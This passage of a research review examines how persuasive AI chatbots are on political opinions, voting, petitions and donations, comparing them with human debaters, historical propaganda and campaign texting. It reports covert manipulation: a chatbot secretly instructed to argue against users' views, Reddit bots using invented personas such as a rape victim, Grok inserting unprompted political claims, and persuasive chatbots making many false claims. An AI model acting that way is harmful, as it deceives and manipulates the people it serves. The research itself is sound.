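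Personalisation added no more than one point, whichever method was used. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial rating and reasons, and trained others on data that included age, gender and party. Supplying this information in advance may help so little because a chatbot can already adapt to what a person types. The experiments did not test chatbots with access to years of a person's private conversations.

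The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the best model, instructions and training could move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at first.

### Presidential candidates and campaign videos

People often have weak opinions about policies, so changing their preference between presidential candidates is a harder test of persuasion. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Before the 2024 American election, 2,306 people said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* The researchers then randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued for one of the two. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, report that about six minutes with the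 pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. That is about four times the average effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

Similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved supporters of the opposing side by up to 10 points, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. David Rand, a senior author of the study, said about one in ten respondents in those countries reported changing their voting intention, compared with one in 25 in the United States. All these figures measure stated preferences rather than votes. The smaller American effect fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that campaigns rarely change choices between well-known candidates in a general election.

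The comparison with advertising relies on different people in different years. For a question about college fees, however, Chen and colleagues tested chatbots and a human advocate's video in the same experiment, and the chatbots' effect was about 7 points larger. They also had chatbots argue against raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. A technical fault left the video on that subject blank, so they used the effect of a similar advertisement from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 points and the advertisement's was 5.9.

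These figures measure how many more people took the chatbot's side, so they are not comparable with average changes on a 100-point scale. The chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words, while the videos lasted a minute at most, so some of the chatbots' advantage may come from making a longer case.

In a second experiment, in November 2025, chatbots argued against the existing views of 6,157 participants on the same two policies:

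| Model and developer | Average effect (points) | Arguing for the policies (points) | Arguing against them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 18.7 | 26.2 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 15.6 | 20.9 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | 14.7 | 20.7 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 11.8 | 16.9 | 7.9 |

The averages have standard errors of 3 to 5 points, but the models ranked in the same order for both policies. On the minimum wage, where the estimates are more precise, Claude was 6 points ahead of Grok.

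All four models did better when they argued for the policies, which was the Democratic position on both questions. This does not establish that chatbots argue better for Democrats, because the participants who heard those arguments had opposed the policies and may have been easier to persuade for other reasons. Two policies are also too few to represent each party's positions.

### Debaters and canvassers

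A person arguing in a video cannot answer questions, so a fairer comparison has the human persuade by text chat, as the AI does. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations in which 6,923 people in Britain chatted with either a human or an AI, without being told which. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary Prolific members to debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four of the debaters had been world champions. The best performers in each group of experts could win prizes of up to £1,000.

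| Persuader | Number | Preparation | Effect on opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific members | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Choice of issues and about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
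| AI | 6 models | Instructions to supply information | About 12.9 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and showed them what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters wrote longer messages afterwards, but the improvement in their results was small enough to be due to chance. In the experiments with debaters and Prolific members, no individual did better than the AI's average of 13.9 points. The highest estimate for any individual was 9.9 points, for a coached debater.

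The chat rules may have made the humans less persuasive, because they could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of ready answers might do better. Canvassers also normally meet people face to face, and friends or relatives can draw on trust that a stranger lacks. The results therefore apply to strangers typing to each other, a setting that campaigns still use.

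### More information, faster

The leading explanation for the AI's advantage is that it supplies more information in less time. In the first of the 2026 experiments, it wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this explanation by limiting the AI's messages to about the same length as the debaters' and delaying each one by about 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

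The slower AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. People rated it nearly 12 points lower on both the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned, but only about 7 points lower on how well it understood them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in their effects.

The 2025 experiments had already suggested the same thing. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and chatbots told to supply facts were more persuasive than those told to tell stories or appeal to the person's moral values. The most persuasive chatbots made 22.1 claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6, and beat the average persuasive effect by 6.5 points. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 5 of those points.

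The slowed AI is strong evidence that speed and length matter, because the researchers assigned it at random. It is weaker evidence that the number of claims is the reason, because a slower conversation also gives people more time to think of objections. The coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, judging by the reported increase, but were as persuasive as the slowed AI, which made 12. If only the number of claims mattered, the AI should have remained clearly more persuasive.

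Chen and colleagues found a more direct exception when they randomly gave some chatbots the instructions to supply information that Hackenburg and colleagues had used in 2025, and told others only to persuade. With all models combined, the chatbots given the information instructions were no more persuasive than the others. The instructions seemed to help Claude and Grok slightly, but GPT-5's effect was 11.0 points with them and 20.4 points without them.

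A model also rated each conversation for ten kinds of argument. Suggestions for action, such as signing a petition, were associated with the largest changes of opinion, and combative arguments with smaller ones. Citing sources and numbers made no measurable difference. But a chatbot may suggest action only after someone has agreed with it, and argue back only when someone resists, so the kind of argument it used could be a result of whether the person was persuaded as much as a cause. The ratings also measure how prominent the evidence was, not how many claims the chatbot made. The information account therefore explains much of the results of the British experiments, but it is not a general rule for every model.

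### The cost in accuracy

Chatbots that make more claims also tend to make more false ones. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI with web search to check 466,769 claims, and rated 81 percent of them as accurate. Professional fact-checkers' ratings of a sample agreed closely with the AI's. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to supply information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, almost 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

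The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When told to make information up, one model made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims quickly.

In the 2026 experiments, however, participants were about as likely to think their partner had lied whether a small or a large share of the partner's claims was false. They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Persuasion therefore does not depend on accuracy, and the developer's choices affect accuracy more than the audience's scepticism does.

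Instructing chatbots to be truthful helps only partly. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, commenting on Lin and colleagues' study, noted that they can still spread inaccuracies unevenly, according to Nature Asia (2025). Rand pointed out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission", a problem Broockman and Kalla also observed in partisan television.

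### Petitions and donations

Almost all these results are about opinions, but *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) also measured behaviour. Chatbots asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the person entered a name and email address on the petition's page and agreed to receive updates.

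A persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. It also led people to give the organisation behind the petition 4.9 percentage points more of a bonus they had received.

The chatbots that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18. With so few cases, both figures are very imprecise. Standard confidence intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so a moderate link remains possible.

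Comparing the strategies gives better evidence of a difference between changing opinions and getting signatures. Giving facts about the issue changed opinions the most but increased signing the least. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a chatbot that could choose from all the strategies, including emotional appeals and concrete plans for when and how to act.

The chatbot changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, but the increase in signing came mostly from people who already supported it. The signing result resembles the evidence that Nazi radio worked best where antisemitism was already strong. A political movement may likewise find chatbots most useful for getting its sympathisers to act, and a survey of opinions would miss that effect.

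In the last contest between humans and AI, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. They raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is a very small sacrifice, as is signing a petition. None of these experiments measured votes or any act that carried a serious risk.

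### Months later

Some of the change in opinion lasts for weeks. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. News Central TV reported that about a third of the effect on Americans in Lin and colleagues' study also remained after a month.

Much less of the effect remains after several months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 of their participants, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect on donations had also disappeared when people received a new £1 about four and a half months later.

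The remaining 1.9 points are evidence that at least some people had changed their minds rather than just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But a campaign that held one conversation with each voter in winter would have lost most of its effect by an autumn election. Coughlin and Fox News reached their audiences every week or every day. These experiments do not show whether repeated chatbot conversations would sustain or increase the effect, or whether people would tire of them.

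### Opponents and supporters

People who initially disagree with a chatbot usually move furthest. In the 2025 experiments, the average effect was 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed and 9.4 overall. In the American election study, chatbots only slightly strengthened the views of people who already supported the candidate the chatbot promoted. This is partly because someone who already rates a policy at 95 out of 100 has little room to move up.

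In the contests with human persuaders, 48 percent of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human. Some people would have changed their answers without any persuasion, so these figures are not persuasion rates.

The average effects show no sign of the backlash that Serbian radio seems to have caused in Croatia. But the chatbots did not speak for a hostile country or party, and when participants were told the chatbots' purpose, the chatbots were not presented as enemies. Some participants could also have moved away from the chatbot's position without this being visible in a small average effect, as can happen in studies of television.

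### Chatbots that people think are biased

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested whether a chatbot is less persuasive when people think it favours the other party. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held views that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and had ChatGPT try to change these views. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training material leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message included a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

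Without any message, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest message, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less. The message reduced persuasion among both Republicans and Democrats, and the difference between the parties could be due to chance. People who read it stayed interested in the conversation, writing more and arguing back more.

Reputation therefore affects how persuasive a chatbot is, as it did with Russian television in Ukraine, but an accusation of bias left most of the chatbot's effect in place. A few sentences of warning are also much weaker than years of experience with a hostile neighbour.

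A warning about AI persuasion can work without mentioning a political party. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that chatbots can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in opinion by 48 percent (confidence interval 37 to 60 percent). Telling people which side the chatbot would take had no clear additional benefit. The warning did not significantly reduce general trust in AI, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison's messages about party bias reduced it slightly.

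The 48 percent figure is an average of percentages across topics. The warning reduced the change by an average of 2.1 points, compared with an average change of 8.4 points without a warning. That would be a reduction of about a quarter, though the two averages weight topics differently. The warning may have removed a larger share of the actual persuasion, because some of the 8.4 points may be ordinary drift in people's answers, which no warning could prevent. The experiments had no group without a persuasive chatbot to measure that drift.

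The warning clearly reduces persuasion in a conversation immediately after it, but knowing a chatbot's purpose does not make people immune. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia, and it still changed their preferences.

### Attention, willingness and the missing opponent

The researchers paid for their participants' attention. In the British experiments on opinions, people had to exchange at least two messages with the chatbot and could then stop without losing their pay. Most chose to continue, and in the contests with human persuaders a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. But participants had already set aside time for a paid study and had nothing else to do in it, unlike somebody who gets a political message while cooking dinner.

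Participants also volunteered, so the results exclude people who would refuse to discuss politics with a chatbot. Those people may be harder to persuade or react differently. Broockman and Kalla's experiment had a similar limit because it paid Fox News viewers to watch CNN, which few would have done otherwise.

Participants in these experiments could object to what a chatbot wrote, but no opponent pointed out its mistakes or omissions. In a contested election, rivals would answer, perhaps with chatbots of their own.

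*This House Debates AI* (2026) tested a model in formal debates against human experts, who replied to its arguments. Five raters judged the debates without knowing who the debaters were. The model won 51.2 percent of the time and ranked sixth out of 21 debaters. It scored higher than the humans on clarity and confidence but about the same on evidence and on how convincing it was. Raters' own views tended to move towards whichever side they thought had won, whether that was the model or the human.

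## AI persuasion in ordinary use and in the 2026 elections

Researchers who pay participants can make sure that a persuasive conversation takes place, but in ordinary use most people open a chatbot for help with work, homework or a recipe. A company that wanted to influence its users' politics would have to bring the subject up itself. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The insertions were easy to spot. Velez and colleagues tested whether a subtler chatbot could change its users' views without attracting attention.

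### A chatbot with hidden instructions

The researchers emailed nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and offered them a new chatbot that could search the web, write code and hold spoken conversations. It ran on two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another chatbot could bring a summary of their preferences. For four weeks, the researchers paid participants to do tasks with the new chatbot, such as planning trips, so that they would get used to it. Participants' average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

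In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the researchers added a hidden instruction for the chatbot to argue against the user's own position on universal basic income. The chatbot was to raise the subject only where it fitted naturally, at most once per conversation and in a sentence or two. Another 1,106 kept the ordinary chatbot. The remaining 632 also kept it for eight weeks, then had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey. Everyone earned $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

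Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they thought the chatbot had a good chance of persuading people about it. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians from both parties have endorsed similar ideas, and it comes up easily when people ask about jobs or money. The researchers expected almost everyone in the stealth group to encounter the subject, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page, for all three groups. By the end, 60 percent of the stealth group had seen at least one mention, but the subject came up in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

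### Eight weeks against one conversation

In the final survey, 2,566 people answered three questions about basic income. The stealth arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval from just below zero to 0.069), while the open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations.

To make these figures easier to interpret, the researchers treated one question, about a monthly payment of $1,500, as a referendum. The stealth arguments changed the vote by 1 percentage point (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), which is indistinguishable from zero. The open conversation changed it by 21 points (17 to 25).

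Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks found no detectable effect and no sign that one was building up. But the experiment hardly tested repetition, because the average member of the stealth group had only 1.2 conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. The result is therefore little evidence against the idea that repetition made Coughlin and Fox News persuasive.

### Why rarity is only part of the explanation

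Assignment to the stealth group raised the share of people who had at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by 0.51 gives an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on the people the chatbot argued with. This is slightly more than the rough figure of 0.057, which counts every mention of basic income as exposure, but only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

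Greater exposure did not move opinions further either. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would have an opening to persuade them, then compared the top and bottom thirds of the stealth group. The top third averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78.

The models were capable of persuasion. In a separate test on Prolific, one open conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. The stealth messages were much shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 words in the open conversation.

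Timing probably also widened the gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas people might have received a stealth argument weeks before the final survey. If the open conversation's effect faded as GPT-4o's did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, it would fall to about 0.14 after a month. That would be roughly twice, rather than five times, the effect of the stealth arguments on the people who received them. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the first stealth effect was so small, so nobody knows how long either effect lasted.

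One of their own comparisons also suggests that timing mattered. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation in which basic income could be raised within 24 hours of the survey. Among them, the estimated effect on those who received an argument was 0.14. These respondents were not randomly selected, so the figure is only suggestive.

A pilot study better shows what hidden instructions can do. In July, before the main experiment, the researchers randomly assigned participants to a chatbot secretly instructed to argue that social media is good for mental health or to one that gave a balanced account. They then paid the participants to discuss social media with it.

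| What participants received | When researchers measured it | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth arguments on basic income, everyone assigned | After eight weeks | 0.034 |
| Stealth arguments on basic income, people who received one | After eight weeks | 0.068 |
| Hidden slant in a discussion of social media | Within about a week | 0.17 |
| The same | About three weeks later | 0.10 |
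| The same | About nine weeks later | 0.03, not significant |
| One open conversation on basic income | Immediately | 0.36 |

The pilot's effect was five times that of the stealth arguments, although the chatbot never disclosed its purpose. The researchers had not preregistered the pilot, and social media is not a party issue, but the result suggests that secrecy was not the reason the stealth arguments were weak. A hidden slant can be effective when the conversation is already about the subject, so it matters how often people raise politics themselves.

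### What users noticed

Even under the restrained instruction, the stealth group was 0.13 standard deviations more inclined than people with the ordinary chatbot to agree that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and 0.12 more inclined to call it biased. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences are small and only just statistically significant. The stealth group trusted the chatbot as much as the others did and sent about as many messages, but the researchers were paying them to use it, so the experiment could not show how many would otherwise have stopped.

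Velez and colleagues infer that a company trying to persuade more people would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, and that either would make the effort easier to detect. To illustrate this, they generated a second reply to each of 437 real opening messages, using the openly persuasive instruction. A program trained to predict which replies people prefer scored the stealth reply higher in 67 percent of pairs. Outsiders could also detect covert persuasion, because it has to appear in what the chatbot writes. An auditor can send the same questions every week and check whether the answers change.

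The trade-off depends on users having alternatives. Germans who disliked Nazi radio could not easily switch to a rival, and a chatbot provided by an employer or built into a phone may also be hard to leave.

### Reasons the effect could be smaller or larger

Persuasion was probably easier in this experiment than usual, because basic income is an obscure subject, participants had to hold ten conversations a week to get paid, and the researchers added features to steer them towards economics. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on polarised issues or in prominent elections.

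Other features of the study made persuasion harder. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could also train the model to be more persuasive or make it draw on slanted sources. Participants had used the chatbot for only four weeks when the arguments began, and they knew they were in a study that might expose them to persuasion. A company could also slant answers on many subjects instead of one, though that would give auditors more chances to notice.

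The sample is another reason for caution. Fewer than one in a thousand invited voters enrolled, and 52 percent of participants in the experiment were registered Democrats, while 16 percent were registered Republicans. The estimate is therefore good evidence about one mild instruction on one subject, but it does not show what a determined company could do with a system that people have relied on for years.

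### A secret test on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich reported far more success in an earlier covert test. They had AI write comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to change it, and can award a "delta" to a comment that does. According to the newsletter *Weekly Roundup (30 April, 2025)*, the researchers found that their bots substantially outperformed humans at changing opinions.

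The comparison between the AI and human commenters was weak because the researchers did not randomly assign the humans to posts. The humans chose which posts to answer, and many may have written only a quick remark, whereas the AI wrote a considered reply each time. A delta is a public courtesy as well as a report of a changed mind, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. Most importantly, people on this forum had asked for counterarguments, which people rarely do elsewhere online.

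The ethical objections were more serious, because the forum's members had not agreed to take part and did not know that they were arguing with machines. Some comments used invented personal histories, including that of a rape victim. Reddit threatened legal action, and the university said the researchers would not publish the findings, so outsiders cannot check them. The test shows that AI comments can go unnoticed for months in a forum devoted to careful argument, but it does not provide a reliable estimate of how persuasive they were.

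### How often people raise politics

The best figures on everyday use come from Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week in September, and its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) adds figures for Election Day. An independent blog post, *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, used data that Anthropic released for April and May, with a narrower definition of politics.

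| Period in 2026 | Type of conversation | Share of US Claude conversations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | Mainly about politics | About 0.5 |
| Late September | Touching on politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75 |
| Late September | About elections or voting | 0.51 |
| Late September | Asking whom or what to vote for | About 0.01 |
| Election Day | Touching on politics | About 10 |
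| Election Day | About elections or voting | More than 5 |

Conversations about elections were thus about ten times as common on Election Day as in late September. There was a smaller increase in the spring, when the share of political conversations in eight states with May primaries rose by about 20 percent relative to 22 states that voted later. People seek information when they have a decision to make, so a yearly average understates how often they consult a chatbot when its answers could affect their vote.

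These shares also count conversations, not people. Members of the stealth group in Velez and colleagues' experiment had about 65 conversations each over eight weeks. If 0.51 percent of conversations concern elections and the subject came up at random, the share of people with at least one such conversation would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0051)^65 ≈ 0.28

More than a quarter of users could therefore raise a subject that accounts for one conversation in 200. The true share is probably lower, because the same politically interested people raise the subject repeatedly. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an October 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a similar share of American adults, 21 percent, said they had used AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, or planned to. The calculation from conversations puts the share of users who ask for a voting recommendation at well under one percent.

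### Advice on how to vote

Most people who brought up the election with Claude wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures. Voters know little about these contests, and the ballot often has no party labels to guide them. Kalla and Broockman's finding that campaigns rarely change minds in general elections may not apply here, because many voters have no opinion to change. If a slanted chatbot can influence votes, it is most likely to do so in these contests, but nobody has measured this effect.

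Chatbots can also affect an election without persuading anyone, because a voter who is given the wrong date or polling place may miss the chance to vote. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported a test of seven chatbots done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14 percent of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got similar results on the website.

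Politicians have started to worry about what chatbots write about them. According to Stocktonia, a California news site, one case study attributed Tom Steyer's defeat in the state's primary for governor partly to chatbots' unflattering answers about his candidacy. Steyer, a Democrat, spent more than $200 million of his own money but came third and narrowly failed to qualify for the general election. The study's claim is hard to evaluate because chatbots largely repeat news coverage, which voters could also read. A candidate with bad press would get unflattering answers and few votes even if no voter had used a chatbot.

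Another study, described in NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*, found that chatbots presented the Republican economic message more coherently than the Democratic one. It attributed the difference to how consistently a party frames an issue in its own material and in the media. If that is right, a campaign could influence chatbots' answers by publishing the same message in many places, without help from the company that runs the chatbot. Velez and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest that biased sources could have larger effects than the hidden instruction they used.

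### Campaigns that text with AI

Some campaigns in 2026 contacted voters first and used AI chatbots to talk with them. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that hold thousands of text conversations a day, using material approved by the campaign, and record what voters care about. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used them even though he called himself "personally pretty against AI". In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a Republican strategist explained that a person usually writes the first message and the AI takes over if the voter answers.

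Few voters reply when a campaign's AI chatbot texts them. In the April race for a seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, texted more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 of them, or about 0.9 percent, replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites another campaign in which 1.7 percent of the targeted voters responded. Vector Political, a texting company, told NPR that 5 to 10 percent of people respond, but also that it had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. Both figures could be true if the company texts each person several times, or if many replies don't lead to a conversation.

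As a rough calculation, suppose each of the 10,000 replies in Wisconsin led to a conversation as effective as the open one on basic income, which changed 21 votes per 100 people in the hypothetical referendum. The chatbot would have won about 2,100 votes. But it is harder to change people's minds about a candidate than about an obscure policy. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, about one American in 25 reported changing their voting intention. At that rate, the chatbot would have won about 400 votes. Both figures are high estimates, because many replies were probably short. Taylor won by a wide margin, so neither number would have changed the result, but either could decide a very close race.

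These campaigns cannot say how many votes their use of AI won. A campaign could easily test texting by withholding messages from a random tenth of its list and surveying both groups afterwards. The firms instead emphasise listening to voters. Vector Political says its clients learn what voters want on a scale that was impossible before, which might help a campaign more than the conversations' direct effect on voters.

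Response rates could fall further. Jessica Alter, who helps Democratic campaigns with technology, told NPR that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. She advised against using AI to "rescue channels that people already hate". North Dakota and California already require campaigns that text with a virtual assistant to say so in the first message. This disclosure may also make the messages less persuasive, as Orchinik and Rand's warning did in paid experiments.

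### Tadepalli's argument from the election results

Tadepalli argues that AI persuasion does not appear to have moved voters in the 2026 midterms, and that its influence would have been visible if AI were as persuasive in the world as it is in studies. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of that. If the advertisements had changed minds, voters should have swung to the Republicans late in the campaign, and the polls should have partly missed the swing. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races, and the Republicans lost badly.

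The inference lacks a comparison group, which the reception design is meant to provide. Suppose AI advertisements won the Republicans one point. Without them, the polls would have underestimated the Democrats by five points instead of four. Nobody can observe the election without the advertisements, and a one-point effect is hard to distinguish from other polling errors. An effect of that size would not be surprising, since the average advertisement that Coppock and colleagues tested moved vote choice by 0.7 points.

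Polls can also be accurate when persuasion has occurred. If an advertisement won over a voter in September, the voter would report the new preference to a pollster in October. Persuasion would cause a polling error only if it happened in the last days or among people who don't answer polls. Party spending is misleading too, because parties spend more where they expect trouble, so a party can spend heavily and lose even if the spending helped.

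The argument also conflates AI-generated advertisements with AI that converses with voters. Using AI to produce an advertisement more cheaply does not make viewers pay more attention to it. Chatbots' advantage in experiments comes from conversation, and Democratic candidates and their allies also used conversational AI, as Parsi and the Wisconsin group did. The Republican defeat is poor evidence that AI advertisements don't work, and Taylor's victory is equally poor evidence that texting does.

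Tadepalli's evidence counts against the boldest predictions. If AI let any campaign shift ten voters in a hundred at will, the side that spent $168 million on it should have noticed, but Tadepalli reports that campaigns themselves acknowledged the advertisements were not very effective. The article's explanation is that participants in experiments volunteer their attention, while real voters delete the text or close the door. This explanation is sound and agrees with Velez and colleagues' results. The response rates support it much better than the polls do, because they directly measure how few people the conversations reached.

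### AI-assisted influence operations

Governments that want to influence foreign voters also struggle to get attention. Since 2024 OpenAI has published reports on covert operations that used its models, including some from Russia, China and Iran. The first report rated five operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures from 1 to 6 how far an operation's material spreads beyond its own accounts. None scored above 2, and Tadepalli notes that many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

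This is evidence that such operations fail, but it comes from a selected group, because OpenAI can report only operations that used its models and that it detected. An operation running an open-source model on its own computers would not appear in the reports, and a skilful operation using OpenAI's models might escape detection. The first report is more than two years old, and models have become much more persuasive since. Although a message that reaches nobody cannot persuade, the scale measures only how widely material spread, not whether it changed anyone's mind.

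*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined how using AI affected a propaganda website with ties to Russia. After the site started using AI, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects. Participants in a survey experiment found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. AI thus let the site produce more articles without making them less persuasive, which lowers the cost of propaganda. The study did not measure whether the site's real readers changed their views, and publishing more articles does not by itself bring more readers.

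Tadepalli also describes hundreds of fake accounts, uncovered by the Midas Project, that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that they persuaded anyone, but offers only personal impressions as evidence. Fake accounts might also influence people without changing their minds about the issue, by making an opinion seem more common than it is. *Musekeweya* appears to have changed how listeners expected their neighbours to react while leaving many of their own beliefs unchanged. Counting replies or changed minds would miss such an effect.

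## What the cases share and where they differ

The largest effects come from broadcasts that people heard for weeks or years, and from chatbot conversations that had their full attention for a few minutes. In most other respects the main cases differ widely:

| Sender and audience | Design | Outcome | Effect | What changed the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTLM to Rwandans, 1994 | Reception | Genocide prosecutions | +12 to 13% per standard deviation of coverage; about 10% of participants nationwide | Larger where fewer people had been to school (suggestive) |
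| Weimar government to German voters, 1930 | Reception | Nazi vote | −4.1 points | Reversed once the Nazis ran the network |
| Nazi government to German voters, March 1933 | Reception | Nazi vote | +2.9 points | Larger in districts with more self-employed people and farm workers |
| Nazi government to German townspeople, later 1930s | Reception | Deportations; antisemitic letters | +21%; +22% per standard deviation of signal | Larger where antisemitism was strong; negative in towns without a medieval pogrom |
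| Serbian public radio, overheard by Croats, 2007 | Reception | Extreme nationalist vote | +2.6 points, or +0.8 with a stricter control | Smaller where the war had hit hardest |
| Russian television to Ukrainians, 2014 | Reception | Pro-Russian vote | Substantial increase | Absent or reversed among people who disliked Russia |
| Coughlin to Americans, 1936 | Reception | Roosevelt's vote | −2.4 points per standard deviation of signal | Larger in Catholic counties |
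| Fox News to Americans, 2000 | Staggered arrival on cable | Republican vote | +0.4 to 0.7 points | Smaller with more rival channels |
| American campaigns to voters | Field experiments | Choice of candidate | 0 on average | Larger when early tests identified persuadable voters |
| *Musekeweya* to Rwandans | Randomised communities | Chance of telling children to marry within the group | From 50% to about 40% | Not tested; everyone listened in groups |
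| Local stations to LRA fighters, 2008–2015 | Reception over time | Fighters and captives returning | About one return in seven | Larger above an hour of messages a day |
| VK users to one another in Russia | Location of early users | Hate crimes | No consistent average effect | Positive in nationalist cities |
| Facebook users to one another in Germany | Local use and outages | Attacks on refugees | About a tenth of attacks | Weaker during outages |
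| Chatbots to paid British adults | Survey experiments | Opinion on a 100-point scale | +12.9 points at once, +1.9 after five to ten months | Smaller when messages were short and slow |
| Chatbot with hidden instructions to American voters | Field experiment | Hypothetical referendum | +1 point (−1.6 to 3.7) | One open conversation: +21 points |

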